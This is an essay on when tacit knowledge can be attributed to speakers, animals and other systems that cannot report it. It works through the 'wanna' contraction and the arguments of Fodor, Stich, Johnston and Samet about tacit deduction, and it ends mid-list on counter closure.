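# Attributing Tacit Knowledge to Systems That Cannot Report It

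## Knowledge that its owner cannot state

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person, an animal or some other system has but cannot put into words. Nobody observes it directly. Philosophers, linguists and psychologists attribute it to a system because it seems to explain something the system does. Since the 1960s they have argued over when they are justified in doing so. Much of the argument has been about grammar, where examples are easy to produce and any speaker can check them.

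Most English speakers accept the question "Who do you wanna beat?", but most of them reject "Who do you wanna win?" They accept "Who do you want to win?", so the problem must be contracting "want to" to "wanna". Few can explain why the contraction works in one question and not the other.

Phonoloblog's *Who do you wanna win?* (2004) reports that the linguist Andrew Radford used almost the same pair, with "Who do you wanna win the race?" as the bad sentence. The observation goes back to Laurence Horn, whose version George Lakoff published in 1970. *The distribution of wanna-contraction*, a set of University of Pennsylvania course notes, quotes Horn's version. "Teddy is the man I want to succeed" can mean either that I want Teddy to do well or that I want to take over from Teddy. With "wanna" in place of "want to", it can only mean the second.

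One proposed rule is that "want" and "to" can merge only if nothing stands between them. Someone might answer the first question with "I want to beat Ann" and the second with "I want Ann to win", where the name falls between "want" and "to". In the second question, "who" belongs in that same place, although English moves it to the front. Under the rule, the empty place it leaves behind still counts as something between the two words, even though it makes no sound.

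The rule may be wrong. Goodall (2017), in *Contraction*, a survey of the literature, notes that many textbooks still teach it but lists several problems with it. Standard theories also put a silent subject before "to beat" (the beater is you), yet that subject does not block "wanna". And "I want to dance and to sing" cannot be shortened to "I wanna dance and to sing", even though no "who" has left a gap between "want" and "to". Some linguists therefore treat "wanna" as a separate word with its own restrictions, and others explain the pattern by the rhythm of the sentence. Goodall finds no consensus. According to Getz (2018), in *Acquiring wanna*, the dispute ran in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* for nearly a decade, until the editor declared a moratorium on the subject. Since specialists disagree about the rule, it is unsurprising that ordinary speakers cannot state it.

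The contrast itself is better supported, though it isn't perfect. Getz had 15 undergraduates, none of whom had taken a linguistics class, ask questions of both types aloud. They said "wanna" in 35% of the questions where the rule permits it and in 2% of those where the rule forbids it. In the Pennsylvania notes' random sample from public-radio transcripts, speakers contracted in 12 of 14 permitted cases and in 2 of 18 forbidden ones. Goodall describes an experiment by Zukowski and Larsen with less clear-cut results, in which 14 adults produced the forbidden form 10.6% of the time, against more than 50% for the permitted one. Two of the 14 accounted for much of that, so some speakers may lack the restriction. The phonoloblog post also quotes a television viewer, not a linguist, who asked "Who do you wanna win, Kelly?" The puzzle therefore concerns the majority of speakers, who do have the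 contrast.

### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is knowledge its owner can put into words when suitably asked, even if the owner has never thought about it before. In *What Every Speaker Knows* (1971), Stephen Stich imagines a Bedouin who always turns the same way at a certain dry riverbed on the route to a village. He has never reflected on the turn, but his knowledge of it is explicit because he can answer at once if someone asks which way to go. If he has never heard of degrees or compass points, however, he cannot say or even understand that the turn is thirty degrees north-northwest, and Stich is strongly tempted to deny that he knows it. He knows only that one turns "this way", which he indicates with a gesture.

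Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a system is unaware of and cannot state, but that is attributed to it because it explains what the system does or knows. Without this explanatory requirement, anyone could count as tacitly knowing anything they failed to mention. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* lists three ways in which, according to the philosopher Martin Davies, tacit knowledge differs from ordinary knowledge. The knower has no conscious access to it. It involves concepts that the knower also has only tacitly, as a speaker might have the concept of an empty place in a sentence. It is also isolated from the knower's other beliefs, so a speaker cannot use what she tacitly knows about "wanna" to reason about anything else.

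The word "tacit" became common largely through Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His standard example was recognising a face. People can pick out a familiar face from thousands but cannot say which features they used, because they attend to the whole face and rely on the features without attending to them. Polanyi applied the idea to swimming and cycling as well as to scientific judgement. Much of what he had in mind is practical skill, and a skill such as staying afloat is neither true nor false. A premise in reasoning has to be something that can be true or false, as the proposed rule for "wanna" is, so the dispute over tacit premises needs a narrower notion than Polanyi's.

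Unconscious belief is a closer parallel. A patient in psychoanalysis may resent his brother for years and deny it when asked, then come to acknowledge the resentment. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1969 that this later recognition "from the inside" justifies the analyst in speaking of unconscious belief, and he thought that speakers have the same experience when a linguist shows them an accurate rule of their grammar. Stich disagrees. He says that anyone who studies the rules of a modern grammar has to deduce their consequences laboriously and check them one by one against examples, without ever experiencing such recognition. The "wanna" rule suggests that each may be partly right. Some speakers might recognise the rule if it were put in terms of Ann and an empty place, but they would not recognise the technical form that Goodall discusses, where the obstacle is an unpronounced element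 bearing grammatical case. Even a speaker who accepts the rule may only have tried it on a few sentences and found that it works, which is how she would judge a rule about somebody else's language.

Tacit knowledge also includes the consequences of a person's explicit knowledge that she has never bothered to infer. Someone who knows that Everest is the highest mountain on Earth and that Ben Nevis is another mountain may never have thought that Ben Nevis is lower than Everest, but she will say so when asked and can give her reasons. She already has the premises and only needs to draw the conclusion, unlike the speaker in the "wanna" case, who has the conclusion (that the question sounds wrong) but lacks the premises.

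### Chomsky's claim of 1965

Grammar became the main testing ground because of a claim about what every speaker has in her head. A grammar here is a finite set of rules and definitions that determines which strings of words are sentences of a language and how they are built. A toy version needs only two rules. A sentence is a name followed by a verb phrase. A verb phrase is either the word "left" or the word "thinks" followed by a sentence. These rules yield "Bob left", "Ann thinks Bob left", "Carl thinks Ann thinks Bob left", and so on without end, because the second rule contains the word "sentence" and so leads back to the first. They also show how the parts group together, with the smaller sentence "Bob left" inside "Ann thinks Bob left". A real grammar has to do this for all of English, and it needs such groupings to specify where "who" belongs in a question about beating or winning.

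A generative grammar states the rules of a language explicitly, without relying on the reader's own feel for the language. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky complained that traditional grammars list exceptions carefully but only hint at the regular processes, since a human reader can fill those in. He claimed that every speaker of a language has "mastered and internalized" a generative grammar. Speakers may be unaware of its rules, and even unable to become aware of them, and what they say about their knowledge of the language may be mistaken. Chomsky compared this with vision. The aim of a theory of vision is to explain what people see and by what mechanisms, and people's own accounts of why they see it are at most evidence for the theory.

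Chomsky added that a generative grammar is not a model of a speaker or a hearer, a qualification that both his critics and his admirers have tended to overlook. If the grammar derives a sentence in five steps, the speaker need not go through five steps, or any steps, to produce it. Yet he also expected a reasonable model of language use to include the grammar as a basic component. His claim is therefore stronger than saying that the grammar describes English correctly, but weaker than saying how a speaker's mind uses it, and it isn't easy to tell what evidence would bear on the claim.

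Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance makes this harder still. Competence is the speaker's knowledge of the language, and performance is what she actually says, including false starts, lapses of memory and changes of plan. A linguist can therefore attribute the viewer's question "Who do you wanna win, Kelly?" to a slip, and that might be right. The Pennsylvania notes suggest more specifically that fast speech can reduce "want to" until it sounds like "wanna", without the speaker having chosen the short form. Linguists can test that explanation against recordings. But if a theorist dismisses every counterexample as "performance" without explaining how it arose, the rule can't be refuted and no longer predicts what speakers will say.

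### What a speaker might be said to know

Stich pointed out that talk of "knowing a grammar" conflates knowledge of several different things. The most general are universals, principles that hold for every human language. Chomsky attributed tacit knowledge of these to the child. For "wanna", the universal might be that sounds cannot merge across the empty place left by a moved question word. The rules of one language, such as the English rule about "want" and "to", are less general. The most specific are the consequences of those rules for particular sentences, such as that "Who do you wanna beat?" is good English and "Who do you wanna win?" is not.

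People who accept one of these kinds of knowledge often reject another. Gilbert Harman, one of Chomsky's early critics, allowed that speakers have a sort of intuitive knowledge of the consequences of the rules but denied that this is knowledge of the rules themselves, while Nagel defended knowledge of rules as well. Stich denied that speakers have any of these kinds of knowledge. He argues that some competent speakers could never understand a statement of the universals or rules, however patiently a linguist explained it, so if they do know them, this is a very strange case of knowledge. We might still call it knowledge if that explained something, but Stich thinks it explains nothing, just as physics can describe a projectile's path without anyone supposing that the projectile knows physics.

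Stich's case against knowledge of the consequences is subtler, and he admits that he is more convinced of it than his arguments justify. An informant who sorts good strings from bad may have no concept of grammaticality and know only that this string belongs with those ones. Stich says she also learns this only on hearing the string, much as a person learns how a wine tastes by tasting it, so she hasn't known it since childhood. This may well be right, but it weakens the case for tacit knowledge less than it seems to. Stich grants that once the linguist has asked, the speaker commonly does know something about the sentence, and one can still ask how she came to know it. That is enough to start an argument for tacit knowledge, which reasons from something the speaker knows back to the only premise from which, supposedly, she could have derived it.

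### Good arguments and rules that merely fit

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. Here is a valid argument about the example:

1. "Want" and "to" cannot merge across the empty place left by "who".
2. In "Who do you want to win?", that place lies between "want" and "to".
3. So "Who do you wanna win?" is not acceptable.

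Anyone who accepts the first two lines must accept the third, so the argument is valid. Whether it is also sound depends on the first line, which linguists dispute. The same conclusion also follows from the premises "'Want' and 'to' never merge in a question" and "'Who do you want to win?' is a question", but the first of these is clearly false, since "Who do you wanna beat?" is acceptable. A valid argument can therefore have a true conclusion and a false premise.

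Even if the first argument is sound, the speaker's connection with it might be slight. Someone conforms to a rule if she behaves as the rule requires, whatever produces the behaviour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a cyclist rounding a corner, whose movements fit a complicated set of equations that she has never seen and does not need. Someone is guided by a rule only if the rule, or some state with the same content, is among the causes of what she does. A learner who reads the "wanna" rule in a textbook and checks each question against it before speaking is explicitly guided by it. Native speakers do not do this, but defenders of tacit knowledge want to say that they are more like the learner than the cyclist. W. V. Quine challenged Chomsky on this point, because many different rules can fit the same behaviour.

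### Systems that cannot report anything

A native speaker is in one way easier to study than an infant or an animal, because she can talk. She cannot state the rule, but she can say that "Who do you wanna win?" sounds wrong, so an investigator has her conclusion in words and needs to infer only the premise. If a baby stares longer at one scene than at another, an investigator must first argue that the baby expected something, then work out what it expected, and then infer the premise behind that expectation, and each step can fail independently.

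Silence is also weaker evidence in these cases. An adult who can discuss her own language at length but can say nothing about "wanna" has shown that she can't access this piece of knowledge, if she has it. A baby can't report anything, even what it may be fully aware of, so its silence doesn't show that its knowledge is inaccessible. Nagel's test of recognition from the inside can't be used on a baby either.

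Some systems that cannot report their knowledge are parts of a person's mind. The visual system tends to treat light as coming from above, so a disc with shading at the bottom looks like a bump and the same disc upside down looks like a dent. The viewer can report seeing a bump, but unless she has read about the assumption about light, she doesn't know that her vision relies on it. Psychologists call a specialised part of the mind like this, which works largely in isolation from the rest, a module. A person can report a module's output but not the process that produced it.

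Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples by adjusting large numbers of internal connections, and only some can put an explanation into words. A network that sorts photographs produces labels but cannot explain them. A network trained on large amounts of text can write a paragraph about why "Who do you wanna win?" is bad English. But that text may well have included linguists' discussions of "wanna", which the network could reproduce even if the rule plays no part in how it handles such questions itself.

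## The argument from a tacit deduction

In 1968 Jerry Fodor published *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*. Stich and Nichols later called it perhaps the earliest philosophical account of how people's behaviour could be explained by a theory they have no conscious access to. Fodor wanted a test for when someone knows how something is done even though she can't say how. The argument from a tacit deduction developed from the objections to his test.

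### Fodor's simulations

One of Fodor's examples is tying a shoe. Most adults can do it, but hardly anyone can say which muscles to contract and in what order. Fodor supposed that the nervous system holds instructions for the task, broken into steps so simple that it needs no further instructions to carry them out. He pictured a little man in the head who follows a manual on shoe-tying. The little man is a figure of speech for stored information, but Fodor seriously meant that the manual belongs to the person too ("surely whatever is his is yours", as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

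Fodor would find out what the manual contains by building a machine that does the same job. On his test, if an organism knows how to do something but can't explain how, and the best simulation of its behaviour runs through a certain sequence of steps, then the organism tacitly knows those steps. He relied on the principle that like effects have like causes. The machine and the person both tie shoes. We know from the machine's program how it does this, so we may infer that the person does it the same way.

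In the doctoral dissertation *Tacit Knowledge*, Samet (1980) objects that this inference shows at most that a similar process occurs in the machine and the person. To conclude that the person knows the steps, Fodor must also assume that the machine knows them, which is at least as doubtful. Samet sees no more reason to think that a simulated speaker knows anything than that a simulated car crash injures anyone.

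Samet also points out that the little man could have other manuals. The body controls its breathing to keep enough oxygen in the blood, so we could imagine a little man with a manual on oxygen levels. If we tacitly know whatever is in his manuals, then everyone tacitly knows the principles of respiratory control. Fodor could answer that his test covers only things we know how to do, and that regulating our blood oxygen isn't one of them. But the inference from what is in the little man's manual to what we tacitly know doesn't depend on that restriction, so the restriction looks ad hoc.

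Stich had a narrower objection, which is enough to rule out applying Fodor's test to grammar. Rules of grammar aren't instructions for doing anything. The "wanna" rule doesn't specify how a listener should find the empty place or which word to examine first. Many different procedures would sort good strings from bad ones exactly as a given grammar does, and only some of them would use the grammar's rules. So even if Fodor is right, what the speaker tacitly knows is the best sorting procedure, which might not include the "wanna" rule.

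### What the attribution would add

Stich's answer to the question of what every speaker knows is "Nothing, or at least nothing interesting." In *What Every Speaker Knows*, he reaches this answer by first comparing the supposed knowledge with undisputed cases of knowledge. If they differ greatly, he asks whether calling it knowledge would still explain something that would otherwise go unexplained.

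Stich lists three marks of undisputed knowledge. Someone who knows a thing, such as when the last train leaves, has usually had it in mind at some time. She will say it if asked, provided that she is truthful and psychologically normal. She can also understand some statement that expresses it, which Stich regards as the most basic mark. For most speakers, the "wanna" rule has none of these marks.

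Johnston (1977) argues in *What Might Speakers "Tacitly Know"?* that the first two marks can't count against tacit knowledge, since their absence is what makes it tacit. That seems right. She takes the third more seriously, because she holds that people can tacitly know only what they could also know explicitly. But she thinks most people's failure to understand linguistic theory shows only that they haven't learned any, and she denies that Stich claims more than this. Stich does appear to claim more, since he thinks some competent speakers could never understand it. But he offers no evidence about such people, so Johnston can still say the claim is unjustified.

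Johnston's own condition would have a large effect outside linguistics. A baby may grow up to state the principles of grammar, but a sparrow will never state the principles of nest building, so under this condition it can't tacitly know them. Yet Johnston later lists tacit knowledge among the possible explanations of how sparrows build nests, without saying how this fits with her condition.

Stich's comparison with a projectile belongs to the second part of his test. Saying that the projectile implicitly knows the laws of its flight would predict nothing new and would not change the evidence for those laws. Stich says that, in the same way, if a grammar correctly describes which sentences a speaker will accept, it adds nothing to say that she knows the grammar.

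If a speaker recognised a rule "from the inside", as Nagel describes, attributing unconscious knowledge of the rule to her would help explain that recognition. Nagel requires that her acknowledgement of the rule not rest merely on observing her own behaviour. A patient who reasons that he has avoided his brother for years, and so must resent him, doesn't meet this condition, because a stranger with the same facts could reach the same conclusion. Stich agrees that an attribution of unconscious knowledge needs some further fact of this kind to explain, and disputes only that speakers have the experience of recognition.

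The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even a speaker who passed Nagel's test might not use the rule in ordinary conversation. A racing cyclist interviewed in his garage may show that he knows a lot about how his bicycle works, but it doesn't follow that he uses this knowledge during the race.

### Deductions in place of simulations

The best reply to the projectile comparison came from Graves, Katz, Nishiyama and colleagues (1973), in *Tacit Knowledge*. As Samet reports their argument, they give up inferring tacit knowledge from skill alone. They concede that if speaking were just like cycling, there would be no reason to credit either the speaker or the cyclist with knowledge of hidden rules. But a speaker can also judge that "Who do you wanna win?" is wrong, and she can judge any number of sentences she has never met before. These judgements are explicit knowledge, and something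 has to explain how she came by them.

They explain what a speaker knows about sentences by saying that she unconsciously deduces it from rules she tacitly knows. Samet quotes their criterion that something is tacitly known if it is "one of the propositions from which the person has deduced" something she knows. The criterion doesn't apply to a projectile, which has no knowledge whose origin needs explaining. Stich can't easily object, because he grants that a speaker knows something about a sentence once she has been asked.

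A cyclist also has some explicit knowledge, such as that he will crash if the front wheel comes off. Samet considers whether this is a reason to attribute tacit knowledge of mechanics to him after all. He answers that a reflective cyclist picks up such generalisations while riding, much as a speaker may notice that most English plurals end in "s". What the cyclist has seen and heard is enough to explain how he knows them. A speaker's verdict on a new sentence isn't such a generalisation, and she may never have encountered that sentence before.

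Graves and colleagues also reason from similar effects to similar causes, but they compare the speaker with a linguist instead of a machine. A field linguist who has worked out the grammar of a language can deduce from her rules that a string of words is ungrammatical. A native speaker gives the same verdict. We know that the linguist has the rules because she wrote them down, whereas the machine's knowledge is itself in doubt.

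The argument can still go wrong. Samet describes a man with rheumatism whose predictions of rain match those of professional meteorologists, though he has no idea why he is so accurate. Nobody would conclude that he has tacit knowledge of satellite photographs. Besides the fact that a less far-fetched explanation is available, Samet gives two reasons. If the man had the meteorologists' information, he ought to know more than he does, such as how heavy the rain will be and when it will stop. There is also no credible account of how he could have got information from photographs he has never seen.

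The native speaker is a little like this man. The linguist can say which rule "Who do you wanna win?" breaks, but the speaker can't. Samet, whose dissertation Katz supervised, replies that we should expect this when the rules are tacit. In his example, a machine built to check whether arguments are valid only has to deliver verdicts. It needn't be able to print the rules of logic or report how many times it used each one. This explains why a speaker could have rules and be unable to report them. But a machine's correct verdicts are weak evidence that anything in it knows the rules, so the example also helps Samet's opponents. His second reason leads to the question of how children acquire a grammar, and whether they could do so without innate knowledge.

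### Johnston's definition and principle

Johnston accepts, for the sake of argument, that speakers have tacit knowledge of some rules. Her aim is to show that this won't give Chomsky's followers the specific innate ideas they want, and to do so she has to state their argument more exactly. She begins by defining a tacit deduction. A person, A, has tacitly deduced a conclusion, p, from a premise, r, if four conditions hold:

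1. p follows validly from r.
2. p is not "directly evident".
3. A is not aware of r.
4. Nothing else explains A's awareness of p, which Johnston glosses as "any combination of A's knowledge and/or belief statements".

A is of course unaware of the deduction as well. Johnston then formulates the principle that she thinks Graves and colleagues need, which is the attribution principle. Set out as an argument, it runs:

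1. A knows that p.
2. p is the conclusion of a sound argument from r.
3. Only a tacit deduction from r can explain A's knowledge that p.
4. Therefore, A tacitly knows that r.

She asks for a sound argument because nobody can know something false. She finds the principle "formally acceptable" but criticises the third line, since incompatible grammars may account for the same judgements.

Suppose an ordinary English speaker knows that "Who do you wanna win?" is unacceptable. Suppose also that "want" and "to" can't merge across the empty place left by "who", and that the sentence is unacceptable because it follows from this rule. If there is no other way to explain how she knows the sentence is unacceptable, then she tacitly knows the rule.

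But p doesn't follow from r. The rule mentions an empty place but doesn't specify where it is in this question. "What do you wanna win?" sounds fine. Its answer would be something like "I want to win a car", so the empty place comes after "win", and "want" and "to" can merge. The two questions differ only in their first word, and a speaker who had the rule but no analysis of their structure could not tell which of them it forbids. The deduction therefore needs a second tacit premise, that in "Who do you want to win?" the empty place lies between "want" and "to".

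The deduction also needs a premise connecting breaking the rule with being unacceptable, and a premise that "wanna" in this sentence is a merged "want to". Stich noticed a general form of this problem. He observes that nothing follows about any sentence from the rules of a grammar until we combine them with definitions, such as a definition of what it is for the rules to generate a sentence. He remarks that philosophers who say that speakers know the rules never seem to say that speakers also know the definitions.

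Johnston's principle is easy to repair. We could let r stand for all the premises joined together, or allow several premises, as the wording of the 1973 criterion already does. But then we have to attribute much more knowledge to the speaker. She can't have stored the premise about the empty place as a child, because she may never have met this question before. She has to work it out when she hears the words, presumably from further rules about how English forms questions. We therefore end up crediting her with a good part of English grammar, rather than just one rule about "wanna". The deduction is also unsound if any of the other premises is wrong.

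### Whether the speaker knows the conclusion

Stich argues against the first line of the principle, which looks like the safest, starting from a puzzle about the word "grammatical". He holds that a sentence is grammatical if the correct grammar of the language classifies it as grammatical. An ordinary speaker has no such grammar to consult, so she seems to have no justification for judging that a sentence is grammatical. Yet linguists use these judgements as their main evidence in constructing the grammar.

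Stich avoids this conclusion by saying that speakers judge something other than grammaticality. An informant may know only that one string sounds like the linguist's examples and another does not, just as the Bedouin knows the turn but not its bearing. The first string is grammatical, but she doesn't recognize it as grammatical.

If this is all she knows, the deduction fails even if there are no rival explanations. The "wanna" rule and the structure of the question may together imply that the question is bad English, but they don't imply that it sounds different to her from some list of other sentences. That conclusion would also require premises about her hearing and her sense of similarity, which aren't rules of English.

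As a compromise, Johnston proposes that speakers judge strings acceptable, unacceptable or questionable, where a questionable string is one the speaker doesn't know how to classify. Nobody needs a grammar to find a string unacceptable, so the puzzle disappears. The linguist builds a grammar from the clear judgements and uses it to classify the questionable strings. Johnston admits that this loses some of the data, such as judgements about which words form a noun phrase, but she thinks enough remains to construct a grammar. She also says that judging acceptability presumably takes more complex concepts than making a perceptual judgement, which would leave something for tacit knowledge to explain. She gives no argument for this claim, which is the one Stich would dispute.

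Samet doesn't think any compromise is needed. Number theory defines what a prime number is, but plenty of people who have never studied it know that three is prime. Similarly, a speaker could recognise an ungrammatical sentence without having the theory that defines ungrammaticality. This seems a good answer to the puzzle. Samet adds that speakers often judge grammaticality and acceptability separately, finding some ungrammatical strings acceptable and some grammatical ones unacceptable. If so, Johnston's version of the deduction needs yet another premise to connect breaking a rule with being unacceptable. For most speakers, the difference hardly matters in the case of "wanna".

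The claim that speakers have knowledge of meaning may be easier to defend. In *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, Waights Hickman argues that speakers know semantic facts and principles, and that this knowledge is part of their competence. But she calls it implicit rather than tacit because she thinks it is rationally accessible to them. If she is right, Stich's "nothing interesting" is too strong, but her argument doesn't show that speakers know rules they cannot access.

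Stich's comparison with perception raises a further difficulty. He contrasts perceptual reports with long-standing beliefs to support his view that a speaker learns about a sentence only on hearing it. If someone asks a speaker why "Who do you wanna win?" sounds wrong, she is likely to say that it just does. Stich thinks people report their perceptions in the same way. Someone who says that a patch looks yellow to him has no evidence to offer beyond the fact that it does, and philosophers call such a belief "directly evident". A long-standing belief is different because it is always reasonable to ask what justifies it.

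This bears on Johnston's definition, since her second condition is that the conclusion of a tacit deduction must not be directly evident. If Stich is right about the speaker's judgement, the speaker can't have tacitly deduced it, whatever mental process produced it.

Samet argues that "directly evident" conflates two ideas. One is that a judgement comes to mind without any awareness of working it out. The other is that no inference produced it. Much research on vision suggests that the first can be true when the second is false. For example, a viewer may just see a bump even though her visual system has relied on an assumption about where the light comes from. If Johnston's condition is about how the judgement feels, the "wanna" case fails it, and so will most of the cases that interested Graves and colleagues. If the condition is about the absence of inference, it is redundant, because anything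 deduced is inferred. Either way, the definition would be better without it. Stich's comparison then shows that the speaker's judgement feels immediate, which defenders of tacit deductions can accept.

### Mechanisms that contain no premise

Johnston's fourth condition requires that nothing else can explain A's awareness of p, but it is weaker than it looks because the gloss counts only A's other knowledge and beliefs as rival explanations. The condition rules out a tacit deduction from the rule if the speaker could have worked out her verdict from something her teacher told her, but not if a mechanism that involves no knowledge or belief produced the verdict.

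Samet's example of a man with rheumatism shows that this definition is too permissive. Suppose that rain always follows a certain pattern of air pressure, and that the pattern is present today. It follows validly that it will rain. The man is aware that it will rain but unaware of the pattern. His prediction isn't directly evident, at least in the sense that it concerns the weather and not how things seem to him. And since his own accuracy baffles him, nothing else he knows or believes explains it. He meets all four conditions, so by the definition he has tacitly deduced the rain from the air pressure, when in fact he predicts it because his joints ache.

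The attribution principle gives the right answer here, because its third line has no such restriction. The state of the man's joints explains how he knows it will rain, so a tacit deduction isn't the only explanation, and he doesn't tacitly know about the air pressure. Johnston's discussion of sparrows suggests that she would agree. She says that a certain brain structure might produce their nest building, or that their heads might contain Sony-built components programmed for the task, and the birds wouldn't know any principles in either case. The attribution principle alone therefore has to exclude such mechanisms, and a defender of tacit knowledge has to exclude them for speakers as well.

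*Linguistic Competence* (Tienson, 1983) describes what such a mechanism might be like in a speaker, starting with the sentence "Time flies". Most people at first hear only a remark about how quickly time passes. If someone then mentions an official at an insect race, they hear an order to time the flies. Nobody has told them what the sentence means, and they are unlikely to have stored this second meaning, so they must have produced the knowledge on the spot. Tienson reports that Graves and colleagues used such cases to argue that people infer this knowledge from rules, which they must therefore already know.

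Tienson agrees that people produce the knowledge but denies that they infer it. A general-purpose computer can print out sentences by following a grammar written into its program. An engineer could also build a machine that only prints sentences, with its parts arranged so that it acts in accordance with the grammar without containing a statement of it. A pocket calculator already works this way. Its structure takes 0 and 1 and gives 1, but it contains no addition table. Tienson holds that a speaker knows the rules only if she represents them in much the same way as her ordinary beliefs. Whether she does is an empirical question, he says, but she probably does not if Chomsky is right that people are special-purpose devices where language is concerned.

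Samet discusses a related proposal by the philosopher Kitcher, who keeps the first line of the principle and drops the third. Learning a language gives a speaker dispositions that reliably produce true beliefs about sentences, and Kitcher holds that this reliability is enough to make those beliefs knowledge. The speaker would be like people who can tell male chicks from female ones but cannot justify their answers. She would then need no premise from which to derive her verdict.

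Samet replies that grammatical knowledge serves too many purposes for this to be the simpler account. A speaker uses it to judge sentences, to correct other people's mistakes, and to see what is wrong with an argument. For example, Jimmy Carter is the president, and the president gets elected every four years, but it doesn't follow that Jimmy Carter gets elected every four years, because "the president" works differently in the two premises. Kitcher would need either a separate chain of dispositions for each task or some part that they all share, and Samet thinks the shared part begins to sound like tacit knowledge of the rules. It might be, but sharing alone doesn't establish this, since a calculator can use one adding circuit for both sums and multiplications without containing an addition table.

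## What "knows" demands of the premise

Even if a speaker's verdict on a sentence comes from a tacit deduction, rather than from something like a calculator's fixed circuits, she may not know the premise, because it may be false. A false premise can still explain what she gets right. This is why Johnston asks for a sound deduction and not just a valid one.

Imagine a navigator at anchor who watches a bright star set behind an island at nine o'clock. She can't explain how, but she knows that it will set there tomorrow at about four minutes to nine, and she is just as good with other stars. Suppose that the best explanation of her predictions is a tacit deduction:

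1. The stars sit on a great sphere, which turns round a motionless Earth once every 23 hours and 56 minutes.
2. This star set behind the island at nine o'clock tonight.
3. So it will set there tomorrow at about four minutes to nine.

The argument is valid and its conclusion is true, but the first premise is false, since there is no sphere and the Earth turns. Her predictions come out right because a turning sky and a turning Earth look the same from the deck. We should use the old astronomy to predict what she will say about the next star, but she doesn't know that the Earth is motionless, because that is false.

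The weaker premise that the stars return to the same places in the sky every 23 hours and 56 minutes would serve her equally well. That is true, so she might know it. We can't tell from her predictions about stars which premise she relies on, because both give the same times. Asking her about a pendulum might help. A long pendulum left swinging on land slowly changes its line of swing as the Earth turns, which it wouldn't do on a motionless Earth. If she expected it to keep its line, that would be weak evidence that she relies on the false premise, because most people who have never thought about pendulums expect the same.

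Truth is not enough for knowledge, however. Waights Hickman repeats an example from the philosopher Jennifer Hornsby in which Edmund asks his mother whether the ice on the pond is thick enough for skating. She believes it is, but to trick him she says it is too thin. In fact, it is too thin. If Edmund deduces that he would fall in, his argument is sound, but he knows neither the premise nor the conclusion.

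The attribution principle excludes Edmund because it starts from something the speaker knows. It then assumes that someone who knows a conclusion only by deducing it must also know the premises she deduced it from, which philosophers call counter closure. Johnston doesn't state this assumption, but without it her principle would show only that the speaker relies on a true premise. Innate knowledge raises the separate problem of what could entitle a speaker to a premise she never learned.

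### What makes a rule of grammar true

It is clear what would make the navigator's premise true, but much less clear what would make a rule of grammar true. Linguists often write rules as instructions, such as "rewrite 'sentence' as 'name' followed by 'verb phrase'", and an instruction is neither true nor false. In a footnote to *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) explicitly assumes that a rule can be worded so that "she believes that" can go in front of it. The toy grammar's rule is easy to word this way: "A sentence of this language is a name followed by a verb phrase." The hard part is deciding which language "this language" refers to.

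A three-year-old may say "goed" and "runned" as well as "walked". A tacit premise that every verb forms its past tense with "-ed" would explain all three. The premise is false of English, so she doesn't know it as a fact about English, even though it gives her the right answer for most verbs. But it is true of her own way of speaking at that age, and she may know it as a fact about that. Similarly, an adult who happily says "Who do you wanna win?" is either making a mistake about English or speaking a slightly different English correctly.

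Linguists in Chomsky's tradition usually study the individual's own language, which makes it easy for a rule to count as true. Johnston quotes Stich's 1971 statement that the correct grammar of a language is "the best grammar that accounts for all the data and meets certain further restraints". The data are largely speakers' own judgements. Johnston complains that Stich never explains what makes a grammar the best or what the further restraints are. Without that explanation, a rule that fits everything a speaker accepts and rejects can hardly be false. Nothing outside the speaker could refute it the way the Earth's rotation refutes the old astronomy. The soundness requirement then excludes only rules that get her judgements wrong, which would already have failed to explain them.

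The argument for tacit knowledge becomes circular if we require more, counting a rule as true of a speaker only when something in her mind corresponds to it. To show that the deduction is sound, we would first have to show that she has the rule, which is what the argument is meant to establish.

Johnson and Lepore, in *Knowledge and Semantic Competence*, describe a position that avoids the circle. On this position, a theory of meaning has to be true of how a speaker is disposed to use and understand sentences, but it posits no psychological mechanism and can be correct however her brain produces those dispositions. Whether the theory is true and whether she knows it are then separate questions, as they should be. The drawback is that the theory's truth does little to narrow down what she knows, so narrowing it down depends almost entirely on the demand that no rival explanation be available.

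Tacit physics is different, because people's expectations don't make physical claims true. Suppose the best explanation of how someone judges a ball's flight is that she relies on a tacit premise that throwing puts a force into the ball, which gradually runs out. She might judge most throws well, but she wouldn't know the premise, because no such force exists.

The visual system's assumption that light comes from above is a more awkward case. It is true in a field at noon but false in a room lit by lamps on the floor, where a viewer may mistake dents for bumps. We could weaken it to "light usually comes from above", which is true, but then it follows only that the disc with shading at the bottom is probably a bump. Weakening a premise makes it more likely to be true, but can also invalidate deductions that relied on the original.

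### Whether knowledge can come from a false premise

We can also ask how the navigator can know when the star will set if she worked it out from a false astronomy. She is right every night, so it is hard to believe that she is just lucky and doesn't know. We could instead say that a false premise sometimes yields knowledge. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Can Inferences Sometimes Lead to Knowledge Even if Their Premises Are False?*, asks why philosophers are so reluctant to accept this. One of his examples, reasoning from models in which some crucial statements are false, is close to the navigator's case. Another is that "P or not P" follows from P even if P is false, which is less convincing because anyone who can follow the inference could have known the conclusion without it.

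The standard example comes from Ted Warfield (2005). He counts the people at his talk, gets 53, and concludes that his 100 handouts are enough. There are actually 52 people; he counted one person twice who had changed seats. It seems obvious that he knows he has enough handouts, even though he reasoned from a false premise.

Warfield's example threatens counter closure, although it doesn't strictly refute the attribution principle, which applies only where the premise is true. If someone can know a conclusion she drew from a falsehood, it seems she could also know one she drew from a truth she doesn't know. A tacit deduction would then not show that the speaker knows the premise.

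The most relevant reply is from Ball and Blome-Tillmann, in *Inferential Knowledge, Counter Closure, and Cognition*, because it relies on tacit knowledge. They agree that Warfield knows his conclusion but deny that he knows it because of the false premise. They call this knowledge despite falsehood. In every such case, they say, there is some evidence and a further tacit truth that meet four conditions:

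1. The evidence supports both the falsehood and the tacit truth.
2. The falsehood entails the tacit truth.
3. The person knows both the evidence and the tacit truth.
4. Her belief in the conclusion properly rests on her knowledge of the tacit truth.

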